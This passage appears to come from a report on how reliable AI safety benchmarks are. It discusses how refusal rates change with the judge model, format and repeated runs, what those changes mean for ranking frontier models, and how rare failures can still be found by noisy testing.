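Changing the judge or repeating the run often erases small differences between models but usually leaves large ones. In Larsen's data, Qwen 3 8B refused 92.5% of requests overall, and the other three models refused between 78.5% and 81.3%. Replacing the judge moved Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate from 79.3% to 83.1%, a 3.8-point change that exceeds the 2.8-point range among those three models. Qwen's 11-point lead is about three times that change, so it is much better evidence of a real difference. Because the test contains no harmless requests, a high refusal rate does not by itself show that a model is safe.

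Even a large lead may apply to only one format, as the reversal between GPT-5.2 and Opus shows. A developer who reports such a lead should test whether it holds in the format and scaffold that customers will use.

Much of this evidence comes from small open models. Zhang and Gringras found the effects of judges and formats in larger models too. The evidence on repeated refusals is weaker, because Larsen tested no model above 12 billion parameters and Broadwater's four models included only one leading commercial model, the older GPT-4o. Verdicts on frontier models may be steadier if those models refuse clearly harmful requests almost every time. For example, GPT-4.1's unsafe rate moved by only 2 points across Zhang's 12 versions, because the model gave few responses that the judge could dispute.

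Smaller errors would not necessarily make frontier models easier to rank, because the gaps between them may shrink too. The models that consistently ranked at either end in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study included some that developers had altered to stop refusing requests. A comparison of frontier models from major companies has no such outliers, so a larger share of its pairs may be too close to separate. None of these experiments tested whether models deceive their developers or can help build weapons of mass destruction, and the errors in those tests could be larger or smaller.

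A safety benchmark can be useful even if it does not rank models well. A failure that occurs in 1% of responses will appear at least once in 300 independent trials about 95% of the time. If a person reads the response and confirms that it is harmful, the developer has found a real problem, even if the benchmark's average score is unreliable. This is a good reason to keep running noisy tests and to read the failures they flag. But the number of failures found also depends on how hard the testers looked, so they can use it to judge which of two models is safer only if they tested both in the same way.
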